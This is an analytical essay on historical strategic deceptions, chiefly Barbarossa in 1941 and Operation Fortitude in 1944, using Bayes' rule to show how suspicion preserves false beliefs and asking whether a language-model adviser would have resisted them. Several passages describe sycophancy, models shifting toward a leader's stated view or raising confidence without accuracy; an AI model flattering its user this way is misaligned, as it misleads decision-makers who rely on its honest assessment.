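# Historical strategic deceptions and whether AI-assisted analysis would have resisted them

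## How strategic deception works and why it plays to existing beliefs

Strategic deception is a planned effort to make another state's leaders believe something false so that they act against their own interest. States use it mostly in war, to conceal where or when they will attack. They also use it in peacetime. Germany disguised its rearmament from Allied inspectors in the 1920s, and Israel and India hid their work on nuclear weapons. In 1941 Germany misled Stalin about its coming invasion of the Soviet Union. In 1944 the Allies kept the German command waiting for a landing at Calais for weeks after the real one in Normandy, and in 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. The victims in these cases had accurate warnings and explained them away. AI systems can now read and weigh large numbers of intelligence reports, which raises the question of whether they would have explained away the same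 warnings.

Strategic deception is still in use. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) calls denial and deception the easiest way to achieve surprise, and gives the example of Russia disguising its preparations against Ukraine in 2022 as training exercises.

Denial means hiding true information from an opponent, as distinct from supplying false information. Godson and Wirtz (2000) note in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that the two usually go together, since a false story lasts only while the truth stays hidden. They reserve the word "strategic" for matters that a head of state, cabinet member or senior commander would deal with personally. A channel is any route by which information reaches an intelligence service, such as agents, intercepted radio traffic, photographs, newspapers or diplomats' conversations. Godson and Wirtz think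 information is often more convincing when the target seems to have come across it by accident.

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, was among the first works to distinguish the two kinds of deception. Misleading deception makes the target confident in one false answer. Ambiguity-increasing deception multiplies plausible answers so that the target hesitates or spreads its forces. The distinction remains in current doctrine, including the U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024).

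### The steps of a deception

The Allied invasion of Sicily in July 1943 shows the steps in order. After the Allied victory in North Africa, Sicily was the obvious next target, and the Germans expected an attack there. The Allies still wanted to invade Sicily, so they had to make the Germans less sure it was the target.

A deceiver begins by choosing a false story. Daniel and Herbig distinguish three aims for it: to shape what the target believes, to change what the target does as a result, and to benefit the deceiver through that change. Many deceptions that historians count as successes achieved only the first. To disguise the invasion of Sicily, British planners drew up Plan Barclay, which threatened a short list of other plausible places around the Mediterranean and staged two postponements of the imaginary invasions. According to *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from a U.S. Army manual on battlefield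 deception, they dropped further threats to France and two small islands because so many threats would have strained German belief and made Sicily conspicuous as almost the only place not under threat. The story must also match what the target thinks the deceiver can do. In the summer of 1943 the Allies pretended to prepare a landing in France, but failed to draw the German response they wanted because German intelligence had judged the forces in Britain too small to attempt one.

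The deceiver then feeds the story in fragments through channels that the target trusts. Daniel and Herbig call these fragments signals. A signal might be a newspaper paragraph about a general's travels, a drop in radio traffic, or a photograph of ships unloading. On the target's side, people who monitor the channels pick up the signals, analysts assemble them into a picture, and other officials decide what to pass up to the leaders. A signal may arrive garbled or not at all, an analyst may misread it or throw it out, or an official may not pass it up. Deceivers therefore repeat the story through several channels and surround it with facts that the target can check. One practitioner said that a good deception is 80 to 90 percent true. The best-known signal of the Sicilian campaign was a corpse carrying the papers of an invented courier, which pointed to an attack on Sardinia. Hitler initialled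 the intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders immediately afterwards.

Meanwhile the deceiver hides signs of the real plan, though rarely all of them. In Britain, the security services had turned the whole German spy network and controlled almost everything it sent home. Around the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept reporting what they saw and heard, and deception there was less precise.

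Finally, the deceiver watches how the target reacts and adjusts the story. British codebreakers supplied this feedback by reading German messages, a source known as Ultra. But a deceiver can misread the feedback. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies also staged a threat to Norway. Ultra showed that German troops were staying there, and the planners concluded that the ruse had worked. According to the Army manual, however, Hitler kept troops in Norway because he thought the country was decisive for the war, regardless of the ruse.

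### Magruder's principle

Sicily was unusual because the deceivers had to move the enemy away from a correct belief. Deceivers more often attack where the enemy does not expect them and encourage him to keep expecting them elsewhere. The CIA's 1980 report *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* made this a rule and named it Magruder's principle: it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change it. A planner should therefore find out what the enemy believes before inventing a deception. The U.S. Army included the CIA's maxims in its manual, and a list of ten maxims still appears in New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of the fighting in Ukraine.

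The CIA report tested the principle on a database of large and small military operations, sorting the deceptions by whether they built on something the enemy already believed and whether the enemy was surprised. The U.S. Army reproduces the result. Of 131 deceptions, 110 (84 percent) fitted the target's preconceptions, and these were more likely to achieve surprise than the other 21.

The manual presents this as ample evidence to "confirm the truth" of the principle, but the counts don't support so strong a claim. The 84 percent figure describes what deceivers chose to do, so it shows that planners believed in the principle, but they could have been wrong. The evidence that the method works comes from comparing the two groups, one of which has only 21 cases. Whoever sorted the cases also knew how each had ended, and it is easier to find a preconception behind a deception that worked. Even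 when the target was surprised, the deception may not have been the cause, as the troops in Norway illustrate. Daniel and Herbig see this as a special difficulty with deceptions that reinforce a belief, because the target might have kept the belief anyway and historians "cannot know for sure".

A deceiver can also create the belief that it later exploits. Early in 1942 the Germans jammed British coastal radar every day, gradually raising the intensity, and the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. On February 12 three German warships left Brest and passed through the English Channel before the British understood what was happening. Repeated false alarms have a similar effect. The Army manual reports CIA data in which surprise followed in 92 percent of cases that combined false alarms with other deception, compared with 67 percent of cases that used deception without false alarms.

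### Why contrary evidence and leaks seldom save the target

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to explain why deception usually survives even when the target keeps receiving true reports as well as false ones. An analyst has to give an opinion within days, while the evidence is still vague, so that first opinion comes largely from what the analyst already assumes about the country concerned. Later evidence arrives a little at a time. No single item is strong enough to overturn the opinion, so the analyst fits each one into it, and nobody goes back to review all the evidence together. By then the opinion is also in writing, and the organization has its own reasons to stand by it.

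In the experiments that Heuer reviewed, extra information generally made people much more confident in their judgments but no more accurate. People also trusted a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger amount that contained some contradictions. This helps a deceiver who controls most of the target's sources of information and can keep them consistent.

People may go on believing a deception even after it is exposed. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The subjects went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after learning that the scores were fake. Heuer expected that when intelligence officers learn an agent has been working for the other side, the impressions created by the agent's reports will also tend to remain. British intelligence saw an extreme case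 when it tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, to make the others look more reliable. However blatantly the agent behaved, the Germans would not believe he was disloyal. Daniel and colleagues attribute this partly to incentives rather than perception, because the German officers who ran agents earned more when their agents seemed to perform well.

Heuer found support in the historian Barton Whaley's collection of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79 percent of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. In every case the victim had some warning. These figures resemble the CIA's, but Whaley also worked on the CIA report, so they are not independent confirmation. A collection of famous surprises will also contain few deceptions that the target saw through. Heuer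 conceded that it is hard to show that a mental bias alone caused any particular historical mistake.

Whaley found ten occasions on which detailed plans for an attack fell into enemy hands beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five real sets as fakes. Forgers take care to make the loss of a document look believable, while real losses often look absurd. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft came down in Belgium with officers carrying the plans for the attack on Belgium and Holland, which they tried and failed to burn. The Belgian authorities decided that the Germans could not be so careless and that the papers must be a trick.

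The victims in the four cases of real plans were alert to deception, and their alertness misled them. Heuer's explanation is that someone who suspects a trick looks for evidence that seems wrong, which is whatever conflicts with their existing beliefs. If the deceiver is feeding those beliefs, the analyst discards the true reports and keeps the planted ones.

### Bayes' rule and the cost of suspicion

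Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, shows how large this effect can be. The rule is simplest when written with odds. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, gives the odds after the evidence as the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, thought the rule especially well suited to warning of attack, where the analyst has to compare two hypotheses, that an attack is imminent and that it is not.

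Suppose an analyst is 80 percent confident, or gives odds of 4 to 1, that an enemy will land at site A rather than the only alternative, site B. A report arrives that points to B. Such a report is three times as likely if the site is B (probability 0.6) as if it is A (0.2). Dividing the odds for A by three gives 4 to 3, so belief in A falls to 57 percent. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* has a medical example with the same arithmetic. One patient in five is sick, and sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to test positive. A patient who tests positive has a 43 percent chance of being sick, which is also the analyst's new belief in B.

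Now suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the enemy planted the report, and that a plant would appear with probability 0.4 wherever the landing is to be. The probability of seeing the report becomes an average of the two possibilities:

- if the site is B, half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.5;
- if the site is A, half of 0.2 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.3.

The likelihood ratio for A is now 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6, so the odds fall only from 4 to 2.4 and belief in A falls only to about 71 percent. If the landing is really at B, the analyst's suspicion has helped preserve a false belief. The analyst may go further and reason that the enemy would plant a report about B mainly to cover a landing at A, so that a plant would appear with probability 0.6 if the site is A and 0.2 if it is B. The report is then equally probable either way, and belief in A stays at 80 percent.

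If the enemy really does plant half of such reports, 71 percent is the right answer. The analyst goes wrong by doubting only the unwelcome reports. Suppose an equally strong report pointing to A arrives first, and the analyst accepts it without question. The odds on A rise from 4 to 12, or 92 percent. The report pointing to B then arrives, and the analyst applies the original discount for a possible plant, so the odds fall only to 7.2, or 88 percent. The two reports should have cancelled out and left belief in A at 80 percent. A deceiver can exploit this habit simply by sending reports that favour A.

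People do not usually calculate this way. According to Heuer, they tend to make a yes-or-no decision about a doubtful source, then either ignore the report or treat it as certain. They also tend to change their estimates less than the evidence warrants.

### How a language model is made

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. In the first stage, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. This training gives the model facts, along with assumptions and mistakes common among the people who wrote the text. In the second stage, developers tune the model on human preferences, usually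 by having people choose the better of two answers, training a second model to predict their choices, and adjusting the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Many developers now also use ratings by other AI systems and train on problems with checkable solutions. Because people often prefer answers that agree with them, this stage can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

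The third stage comes when somebody uses the finished model. The user, or a search program working for the user, gives the model documents and a question, and the model produces an answer one piece at a time based on everything in that input. The numbers inside the model normally stay fixed, so it keeps nothing from the documents afterwards unless someone stores them and supplies them again. An intelligence report would reach the model at this stage, and a planted report would enter the input in the same way as a genuine one. What the model learned in the first two stages serves roughly as an analyst's prior odds, and the documents serve as the evidence, but nothing in the design makes the model combine them according to Bayes' rule. It may hold to what it learned in training against good evidence, or accept a document too readily.

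## Barbarossa, 1941: warnings to Stalin and an adviser that serves the leader

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, with at least three million German soldiers and half a million from allied countries. The two states had signed a nonaggression pact less than two years earlier. It allowed Stalin to take eastern Poland and the Baltic states while Hitler fought in the west. Germany also received Soviet grain and oil in exchange for machine tools and weapons. Hitler signed the order for the invasion, Operation Barbarossa, on December 18, 1940. Ten days later, Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported that the order existed, which gave Stalin almost six months to prepare. On the evening of June 21, Soviet troops on the border had still not taken up their firing positions, although the German troops had.

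### The warnings

Stalin received 87 credible warnings in 1940 and 1941, by one count given in Steury's (2006) CIA review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*. Steury cautions that some reports look like warnings only in hindsight. German troop movements in July 1940, for instance, may have had nothing to do with an attack.

Other warnings were much plainer. On April 17, 1941, the Soviet intelligence chief in Prague reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June, citing a senior German officer working under cover at the Skoda factories. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Stalin sent the report back marked in red pencil as an English provocation. A week later, in a report quoted in Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, General Tupikov, the military attaché in Berlin, wrote that a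 clash would certainly come within the year, though he could not say how it would begin.

Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo, had sources inside the German embassy. According to the history blog Film Inspector (2020), Stalin responded to his earlier warnings with insults about his private life, and disregarded further warnings on May 30 and June 1 that detailed German strength. But Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* records that Sorge had also reported on May 21 that the danger might be over for the year.

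Reports from the frontier grew more frequent in June. The Russian Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a catalogue of archive documents, lists a June 2 report to Stalin from Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, about German military measures near the border. Three days later Beria reported on German, Hungarian and Romanian troops there. By June 20 the border guards had compiled a list of foreign aircraft that had crossed the frontier in the previous ten days, and a telegram from Sofia had named June 21 or 22 as the likely date of a clash.

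Churchill and Roosevelt also tried to warn Stalin, who had reason to doubt them. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would gain a great deal if the Soviet Union joined the war.

The most direct warning came from Harro Schulze-Boysen, a German at the Air Ministry in Berlin who secretly worked for Soviet state security. On March 20 he put the chance of an attack at only 50 percent and said it might all be a bluff. According to *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015), the Berlin station reported on June 16 that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on June 22. The book draws on memoirs that Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, wrote in 1970, so hindsight may have influenced the June 22 date.

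### The German cover stories

Germany could not hide the three million men it was massing in the east, so it gave Stalin false reasons for their presence. Murphy found two letters from Hitler to Stalin in published Russian collections. In them Hitler told Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain, and gave his word of honor that he would not attack the Soviet Union. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine, but Steury finds them hard to dismiss. On May 4 the German Foreign Office sent its ambassador in Moscow instructions for combating rumors of war, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*.

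German agents meanwhile fed Soviet intelligence two more specific stories. The political scientist Cynthia Roberts describes them in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin. In one, the German command thought a war on two fronts suicidal, so Hitler would not turn east until he had dealt with Britain. In the other, the troops were there to frighten Stalin into giving up territory or supplies, and Hitler would present demands and then an ultimatum before any fighting.

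Stalin was ready to believe both. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and it depended on Soviet deliveries that an invasion would interrupt. *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (Kotkin, 2017) adds that Stalin apparently expected Hitler to ask for Ukraine, the Caucasian oil fields and passage for German troops going to fight the British in the Near East. He hoped to drag out the talks until it was too late in the year to invade. Stalin had also convinced himself that Hitler was holding back more warlike generals. In Poland in 1939, Hitler had ordered German units back after they crossed the agreed line. Stalin therefore feared that any visible Soviet preparation would give those generals an excuse to attack.

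The ultimatum story made the strongest evidence of an attack almost useless. A state masses troops on the border whether it intends to invade or only to threaten, so news of ten more divisions was about equally probable either way, giving a likelihood ratio close to one. Stalin could accept every troop report as true and remain as confident as before. Barton Whaley later made Barbarossa a leading example of misleading deception.

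The absence of German demands was better evidence. If Hitler wanted concessions in 1941, he had to ask while there was still time to carry out the threat, and by mid-June he had asked for nothing. When Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, sought permission to visit Berlin, the Germans put him off. Each week without demands should have made an ultimatum seem less likely, but Stalin took comfort from the delay. Intelligence reports had named 14 different dates for the attack, all of them had passed, and the season for starting an invasion was nearly over. Some of those reports may have been accurate when sent, since Hitler postponed Barbarossa after deciding on March 27 to attack Yugoslavia.

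### How the reports reached Stalin

Most of the intelligence came from two services: military intelligence, run by General Filipp Golikov, and the foreign intelligence arm of state security, run by Pavel Fitin. Fitin served under the commissar for state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, and sent his most important reports directly to Stalin, Molotov and Marshal Voroshilov.

On March 20 Golikov submitted a summary of his agents' reports that contained a fair outline of Barbarossa. It gave the directions from which the Germans might attack and a likely period, May 15 to June 15. Soviet agents had by then described three versions of the German plan, one of them correct. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He dismissed the rumors and documents pointing to war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps German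 intelligence.

Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Policy Roundtable 1-5BG Response*, quotes Golikov as admitting in 1965, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." His fear was justified. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and had lost the post. The regime shot Proskurov in October 1941, while Golikov prospered.

The June report from Berlin reached Stalin without any such treatment. On June 17 he summoned Merkulov and Fitin, remarked that Germany was apparently planning to attack, and got no reply. He then asked what sort of man the source was. Fitin described a well-placed German who shared their politics and said he had no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed them. On the written report he scrawled an obscene note telling Merkulov where to send his "source" in the German air force, and called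 the man a disinformer. The two officials were uneasy enough to telegraph Berlin to have the message checked, but Germany invaded before they had an answer.

Stalin's top generals were in a similar position on the evening of June 21. Georgy Zhukov and Semyon Timoshenko could see that the Germans were about to attack, but they supposed that Stalin knew something they did not. Zhukov also recalled that anyone who plainly told Stalin he was wrong might end up in Beria's hands without leaving the building.

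### Explanations for Stalin's disbelief

Historians disagree about how far the Germans deceived Stalin. Kotkin thinks Stalin was right to call his intelligence contaminated but could not tell which parts were false, so he rejected the parts he disliked. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* also stresses that the reports contradicted one another. In an interview, *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson says the intelligence included both warnings of a June attack and reports that the British had invented those warnings. Stalin favored whichever reports predicted a later war.

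Kotkin sees delusion in Stalin's conduct, but other historians see a deliberate policy. Geoffrey Roberts finds a "political rationale" in it, according to Bar-Joseph, who disputes his view. The Red Army had performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and was halfway through re-equipping, so another year of peace would have been very valuable. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, believes Stalin did deceive himself about Hitler. But he adds that British intelligence also thought the German build-up was meant to press Stalin into negotiations, and did not fully grasp that war was likely until the end of May. If British analysts misread the same troops with no reason to fear Stalin or wish to please him, the Soviet misjudgment before June needs no special explanation.

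The last three weeks are harder to defend as policy. A leader playing for time would avoid provoking Germany, but he could still take precautions that nobody would mistake for an offensive. Stalin could have issued the order he approved on June 21 a week earlier. It told commanders to occupy the border fortifications secretly and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft, while refraining from any provocation.

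Bar-Joseph puts more weight on fear among the professionals, who expected war but had to yield to Stalin or please him. Fear explains Golikov's summary well, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened on June 17, when Fitin vouched for his agent to Stalin in person, to no effect. Steury concludes that the intelligence services did their job and that Stalin alone was responsible. That seems too kind to Golikov, although Stalin had shaped Golikov's service by removing Proskurov. The explanations are mostly compatible, since Stalin wanted another year, the German story suggested he could have it, and few people dared to argue.

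### Three places for an AI adviser

Fear of arrest would not have influenced a language model in Moscow in 1941, but somebody would have written its instructions, chosen its documents and decided who saw its answers. Its usefulness would have depended on its principal, the person or organization it worked for.

Inside military intelligence, a model would have read the agents' reports and drafted the summaries. It could have tracked which sources had been right before and which predicted invasion dates had passed because of the Yugoslav campaign. It might also have improved the count of German divisions. In June, military intelligence thought only 120 to 122 of Germany's 285 divisions faced the Soviet Union and slightly more faced Britain. The true number in the east was around 200. The mistaken count made German forces look evenly divided between the two enemies, which fit the story that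 Germany would attack Britain first. Whether a model could have corrected the count depends on what the raw sightings contained.

The label on the March summary was the part of this failure most open to change. Even the best agent in Berlin then put the chance of war at 50 percent, so an honest draft would have called the question open. But the model would have taken its instructions from Golikov, who deliberately distorted his reports. He could have told it to treat talk of war as disinformation or rewritten its conclusion himself. An unaltered draft would have helped only if it had also gone to someone outside his control.

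A model in Stalin's office, working under his instructions, could have compared the two intelligence services' reports, a task that otherwise fell largely to Stalin. If asked to test the ultimatum theory, it could have listed the steps Hitler would take if he wanted concessions and pointed out that he had not taken them. This would have addressed the central error of May and June.

But Stalin would have had to ask the model. If he had told it to look for British provocations, it would have found plenty of material, because Churchill did want him in the war. It would then have given him a longer and better documented version of what he already thought. Human advisers depend on cooperation too. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel appointed Yehoshafat Harkabi as intelligence adviser to the prime minister, independent of the army. Barnea (2025) recounts in *Strategic Surprise* that Harkabi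 resigned after a year because he lacked resources and the agencies would not work with him, and no one has held the post since.

**Answering Stalin directly.** If Stalin could have put his question of June 17 to an AI model, he would have had an answer where his officials stayed silent, and that answer would not have rested on Zhukov and Timoshenko's assumption that he had better information. This would have helped more with fear than with flattery, since researchers who measure sycophancy find that models often shift towards a view the user has stated, and Stalin stated his views forcefully. He could also have kept replacing the model until he found an agreeable one, as he had replaced Proskurov with a man who told him what he wanted to hear.

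### Whether better analysis would have helped

The obvious objection in all three places is that Stalin already had the warning. A clearer one might have made matters worse, because he might have taken an unusually persuasive analysis for a skillful provocation. Steury observes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to mislead him, any ambiguity or sign of an ulterior motive strengthened that belief.

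Yet Stalin did change his mind a little, several hours too late. On the afternoon of June 21 he ordered Moscow's air defenses to 75 percent readiness. That evening Zhukov reported that a German soldier had crossed the lines to warn of an attack. Stalin suspected that German generals had sent the man. Timoshenko said he thought the soldier was telling the truth, and the two commanders presented a draft order they had brought. Stalin argued, then gave in, and they left with the order at 10:20. Most of the front-line units it was meant for never received it. The same order, given two or three days earlier, would have reached them and probably saved many aircraft. A model could have helped the commanders prepare their case sooner, but in this case two people Stalin could not easily ignore had to press it in person.

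Even with an earlier warning, the army would have been badly placed. Cynthia Roberts blames the high command as well as Stalin for what followed the invasion. Its plans put most of the army close to the border so that it could counterattack, but the Germans could encircle it there. The planners also assumed that several weeks would pass before the main forces met, although the German campaigns in Poland and France had shown otherwise. Analysis might have helped more with this assumption than with the question of Hitler's intentions. The evidence came from campaigns that everyone had watched, and a staff could have tested the assumption without first persuading Stalin that war was coming.

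### The decision to strike Iran in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, in joint strikes with Israel, and people are now arguing about whether AI advice contributed to the decision. No one has shown that an enemy deceived the American government, so the case resembles 1941 only in how a leader treats unwelcome advice.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* relies on press reports of the White House debate. Early in February, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Trump that strikes could quickly shatter Iran's military and perhaps bring down its government. According to those reports, John Ratcliffe, who headed the CIA, described the idea of toppling the government as "farcical." Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, dismissed it with a profanity, and Vice President JD Vance was skeptical about escalation. General Dan Caine, the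 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, laid out the risks without recommending for or against the strikes. Trump went ahead with them. Just Security calls this pattern "permission capture," in which a leader receives sound warnings but gives more weight to people who make action seem easy. The article does not mention AI.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested another influence in a post he called a "hot take," *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He started from a diplomat's remark that the United States had presumably used AI in its strategy, and gave three reasons why the advice might have been poor. One was that chatbots flatter their users. He found it easy to imagine some leaders of the Department of War succumbing, but offered no evidence that any had. A reader replied that shortly before the war the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had put the chance of installing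 an acceptable government in Tehran at practically zero. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that a model's answer would not necessarily have favored war.

Journalists have documented the use of AI in military operations. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US armed forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the attack on Iran. Experts cited in the article say that AI sorts surveillance data and recommends targets, and one doubts that strikes of this scale and speed would have been possible without it. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Defense One, March 2026) reports that military planners were still using Claude in the Middle East after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. None of these reports describes the president or his senior advisers asking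 a model whether to go to war.

They do not rule it out either. Anthropic learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January raid into Venezuela, and Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. The same article cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot, on its default settings, made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. So Marcus's suspicion is a reasonable hypothesis about staff officers or officials who may have consulted a chatbot. It isn't needed to explain the president's choice, because the press reports already identify a person who gave him encouraging advice and several who told him that advice was wrong.

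Just Security proposes that Congress receive a standard record of what the intelligence agencies had concluded before any use of force, including their confidence levels and any dissents. If that record also contained the questions officials put to AI systems and the answers they got, Congress could check whether flattery had played a part.

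## Operation Fortitude, 1944: the invented army and the failure to revise a belief

Stalin's mistake ended on the morning Germany invaded, but the German command in the west remained mistaken long after the Allies landed. It knew from June 6, 1944, that Allied armies were ashore in Normandy, yet until late July it kept a large force about 150 miles away, waiting for a bigger landing at the Pas-de-Calais. Operation Fortitude was the Allied plan to encourage this belief. Its northern half threatened Norway and its southern half threatened Calais.

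Calais was a sensible guess because it offered the shortest sea crossing, good fighter cover and the most direct road to Germany. The U.S. Army's deception manual says that decrypted messages had confirmed that Hitler expected a landing there, and calls the deception plan perhaps the most striking application of Magruder's principle. At first the Allies threatened many places to create ambiguity. As the invasion approached, they concentrated on making the Germans certain that the landing would come at Calais.

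### The First US Army Group

A second landing needed an army, so the Allies used the First US Army Group (FUSAG), a skeleton headquarters that had done some planning in London and then fallen out of use. On paper it now had eleven divisions, about 150,000 men, in southeast England under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. Some of its units were real and later crossed to France, but others existed only as names and shoulder badges.

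Signals units imitated the radio traffic of an army group preparing to embark, and engineers moored dummy landing craft in harbors and estuaries. The dummies mattered little, because few German aircraft got through to photograph them. Double agents, spies who pretended to serve Germany while working for Britain, conveyed most of the story to the Germans.

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard with the British code name Garbo. He had volunteered to spy for Germany and sent made-up reports about Britain from Lisbon before the British recruited him. By 1944 he claimed a network of 27 sub-agents, none of whom existed. Between January and the invasion, he and his British case officer sent more than 500 radio messages to German intelligence in Madrid. A Polish officer, Roman Czerniawski, known as Brutus, supplied further details of the fictitious First US Army Group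 (FUSAG).

The agents seldom stated a conclusion before the invasion. They reported details such as a badge on a soldier's sleeve or a convoy on a road, and German analysts inferred from these where the divisions were. According to the U.S. Army, successful deceptions often disarm suspicion by making the target work for the evidence.

Foreign Armies West, the German office that counted enemy divisions, estimated in January that about 55 were in Britain, when there were fewer than 40. By the end of May it estimated around 80, when there were about 50. The office added divisions gradually, each on the basis of a few sightings, and was slow to remove one once it had accepted it. Some writers suspect that its head, Alexis von Roenne, also exaggerated deliberately because he expected his superiors to cut his figures.

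### What the decrypts showed

British codebreakers read the messages between German intelligence in Madrid and Berlin, so Garbo's handlers could see which of his reports Madrid passed on, what Berlin thought of them and what it wanted to know next.

The most revealing message came from Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whose reports to Tokyo the Americans were decrypting. In late May Hitler told him that the Allies had about eighty divisions in Britain. Hitler expected diversionary landings in several places, including Normandy, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The Allies read this shortly before the invasion and learned that Hitler had accepted the inflated count and was already prepared to explain a landing in Normandy as a diversion.

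The Allies learned from decrypts what the Germans believed but not always why, as their misreading of the German garrison in Norway shows. Hitler might have told Oshima much the same thing even without Garbo's reports.

### After June 6

The deceivers first had to protect Garbo's reputation, since a spy who failed to warn of the invasion would be of little use afterwards. They let him send a warning in the early hours of June 6, too late to help the Germans. The operator in Madrid was not listening and did not take the message until morning. Garbo complained bitterly. He had now given a correct warning, and the Germans blamed themselves for missing it.

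Shortly after midnight on June 9, Garbo transmitted for about two hours. He said he had consulted his best agents. He listed the divisions still in southeast England and pointed out that FUSAG had taken no part in the fighting. He concluded that the Normandy landing was a diversion, intended to draw German reserves there before the Allies struck somewhere else, probably at the Pas-de-Calais.

The German command had meanwhile begun sending reinforcements to Normandy, including the 1st SS Panzer Division, a strong armored formation in Belgium. On June 10 it stopped the division, kept it near the Belgian coast, and put the Fifteenth Army, which defended the Calais sector, on alert. The next day Berlin told Madrid that the past week's reports from Garbo's network had all proved correct and were exceptionally valuable.

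The 1st SS Panzer Division set off again about a week later and reached the fighting near Caen at the end of June. The 116th Panzer Division stayed north of the Seine until the second half of July, and that month the Germans still had 19 infantry and two armored divisions around the Pas-de-Calais. The infantry began to leave in large numbers only around the time the Americans broke out of Normandy.

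The story became harder to sustain as FUSAG's real units appeared in Normandy. The deceivers replaced them with invented ones, including a Fourteenth US Army. They also gave FUSAG a new commander and spread word that Patton had been demoted, to explain his arrival in France with a different army. In July the Germans awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

### How much of the delay Fortitude caused

Some historians, including Mary Kathryn Barbier and Craig Bickell, think admirers of Fortitude have exaggerated its effect. Hitler and his commanders had expected an attack at Calais long before the deception began, and had already put their strongest coastal army there. The area was also worth defending because it contained the launching sites for the V-1 flying bombs that Germany began firing at London in mid-June.

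Even without the deception, the Germans would have struggled to move troops from the Calais area to Normandy. Allied aircraft had destroyed bridges over the Seine and attacked trains and road columns, while the French Resistance cut railway lines. Many of the infantry divisions near Calais had little transport. Divisions ordered to Normandy often took weeks to arrive and entered the battle piecemeal.

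Even the evidence about Garbo's message is mixed. After the war Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the German high command, told British interrogators he was almost certain the message had caused the change of orders on June 10. But an intelligence officer at headquarters had written on it that it confirmed a view "already held by us." If so, the Germans might have stopped the division without it.

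Air attack explains why German divisions traveled slowly, but not why the command told one to stop or left others without orders to move. The Germans held them back because they thought the Allies had enough troops for a second invasion. They believed there were 80 divisions in Britain, which made another landing on that scale look almost inevitable. It would have looked unlikely had they known there were about 50, many of them due to follow the first wave into Normandy. Hitler came to expect a landing at Calais on his own, but the extra divisions that kept it plausible after June 6 came largely from Fortitude.

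The deception probably still had a modest effect, depriving the Germans of one armored division for about a week and of some others for several weeks. Nobody can say how much of that time they would have lost to air attack anyway.

### What a German analyst could have checked

A patient analyst with access to the files could have found several reasons to doubt Garbo. In his early letters from Lisbon he had described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a liter of wine, though people there drank beer and whisky. His most important true reports tended to arrive too late. In 1942 he had posted a warning of the Allied landings in North Africa, but the British held up the letter until the troops were ashore. He could broadcast for two hours in a country that hunted for illegal transmitters. In July 1944 he reported that the police had arrested him, released him within days and apologized.

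The German network as a whole was also suspiciously safe. Britain had an efficient security service, yet the principal German agents went on reporting year after year. Each escape had an innocent explanation, but the escapes together were much more probable if the British controlled the agents.

The analyst could also have gone through the list of Allied divisions and marked those for which the only evidence was an agent's report or radio traffic. In Normandy the Germans could confirm real units from prisoners and captured documents, including the orders of two American corps. They took no prisoners from the invented divisions. The captured orders covered only those two corps, so they didn't rule out another landing.

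The German navy could have made a rougher check by comparing the fleet off Normandy with its estimates of Allied landing craft. The landings used nearly 7,000 vessels, so a second invasion of similar size would have needed thousands more. The comparison would have cast doubt on an immediate second landing, though ships could return to England and load again.

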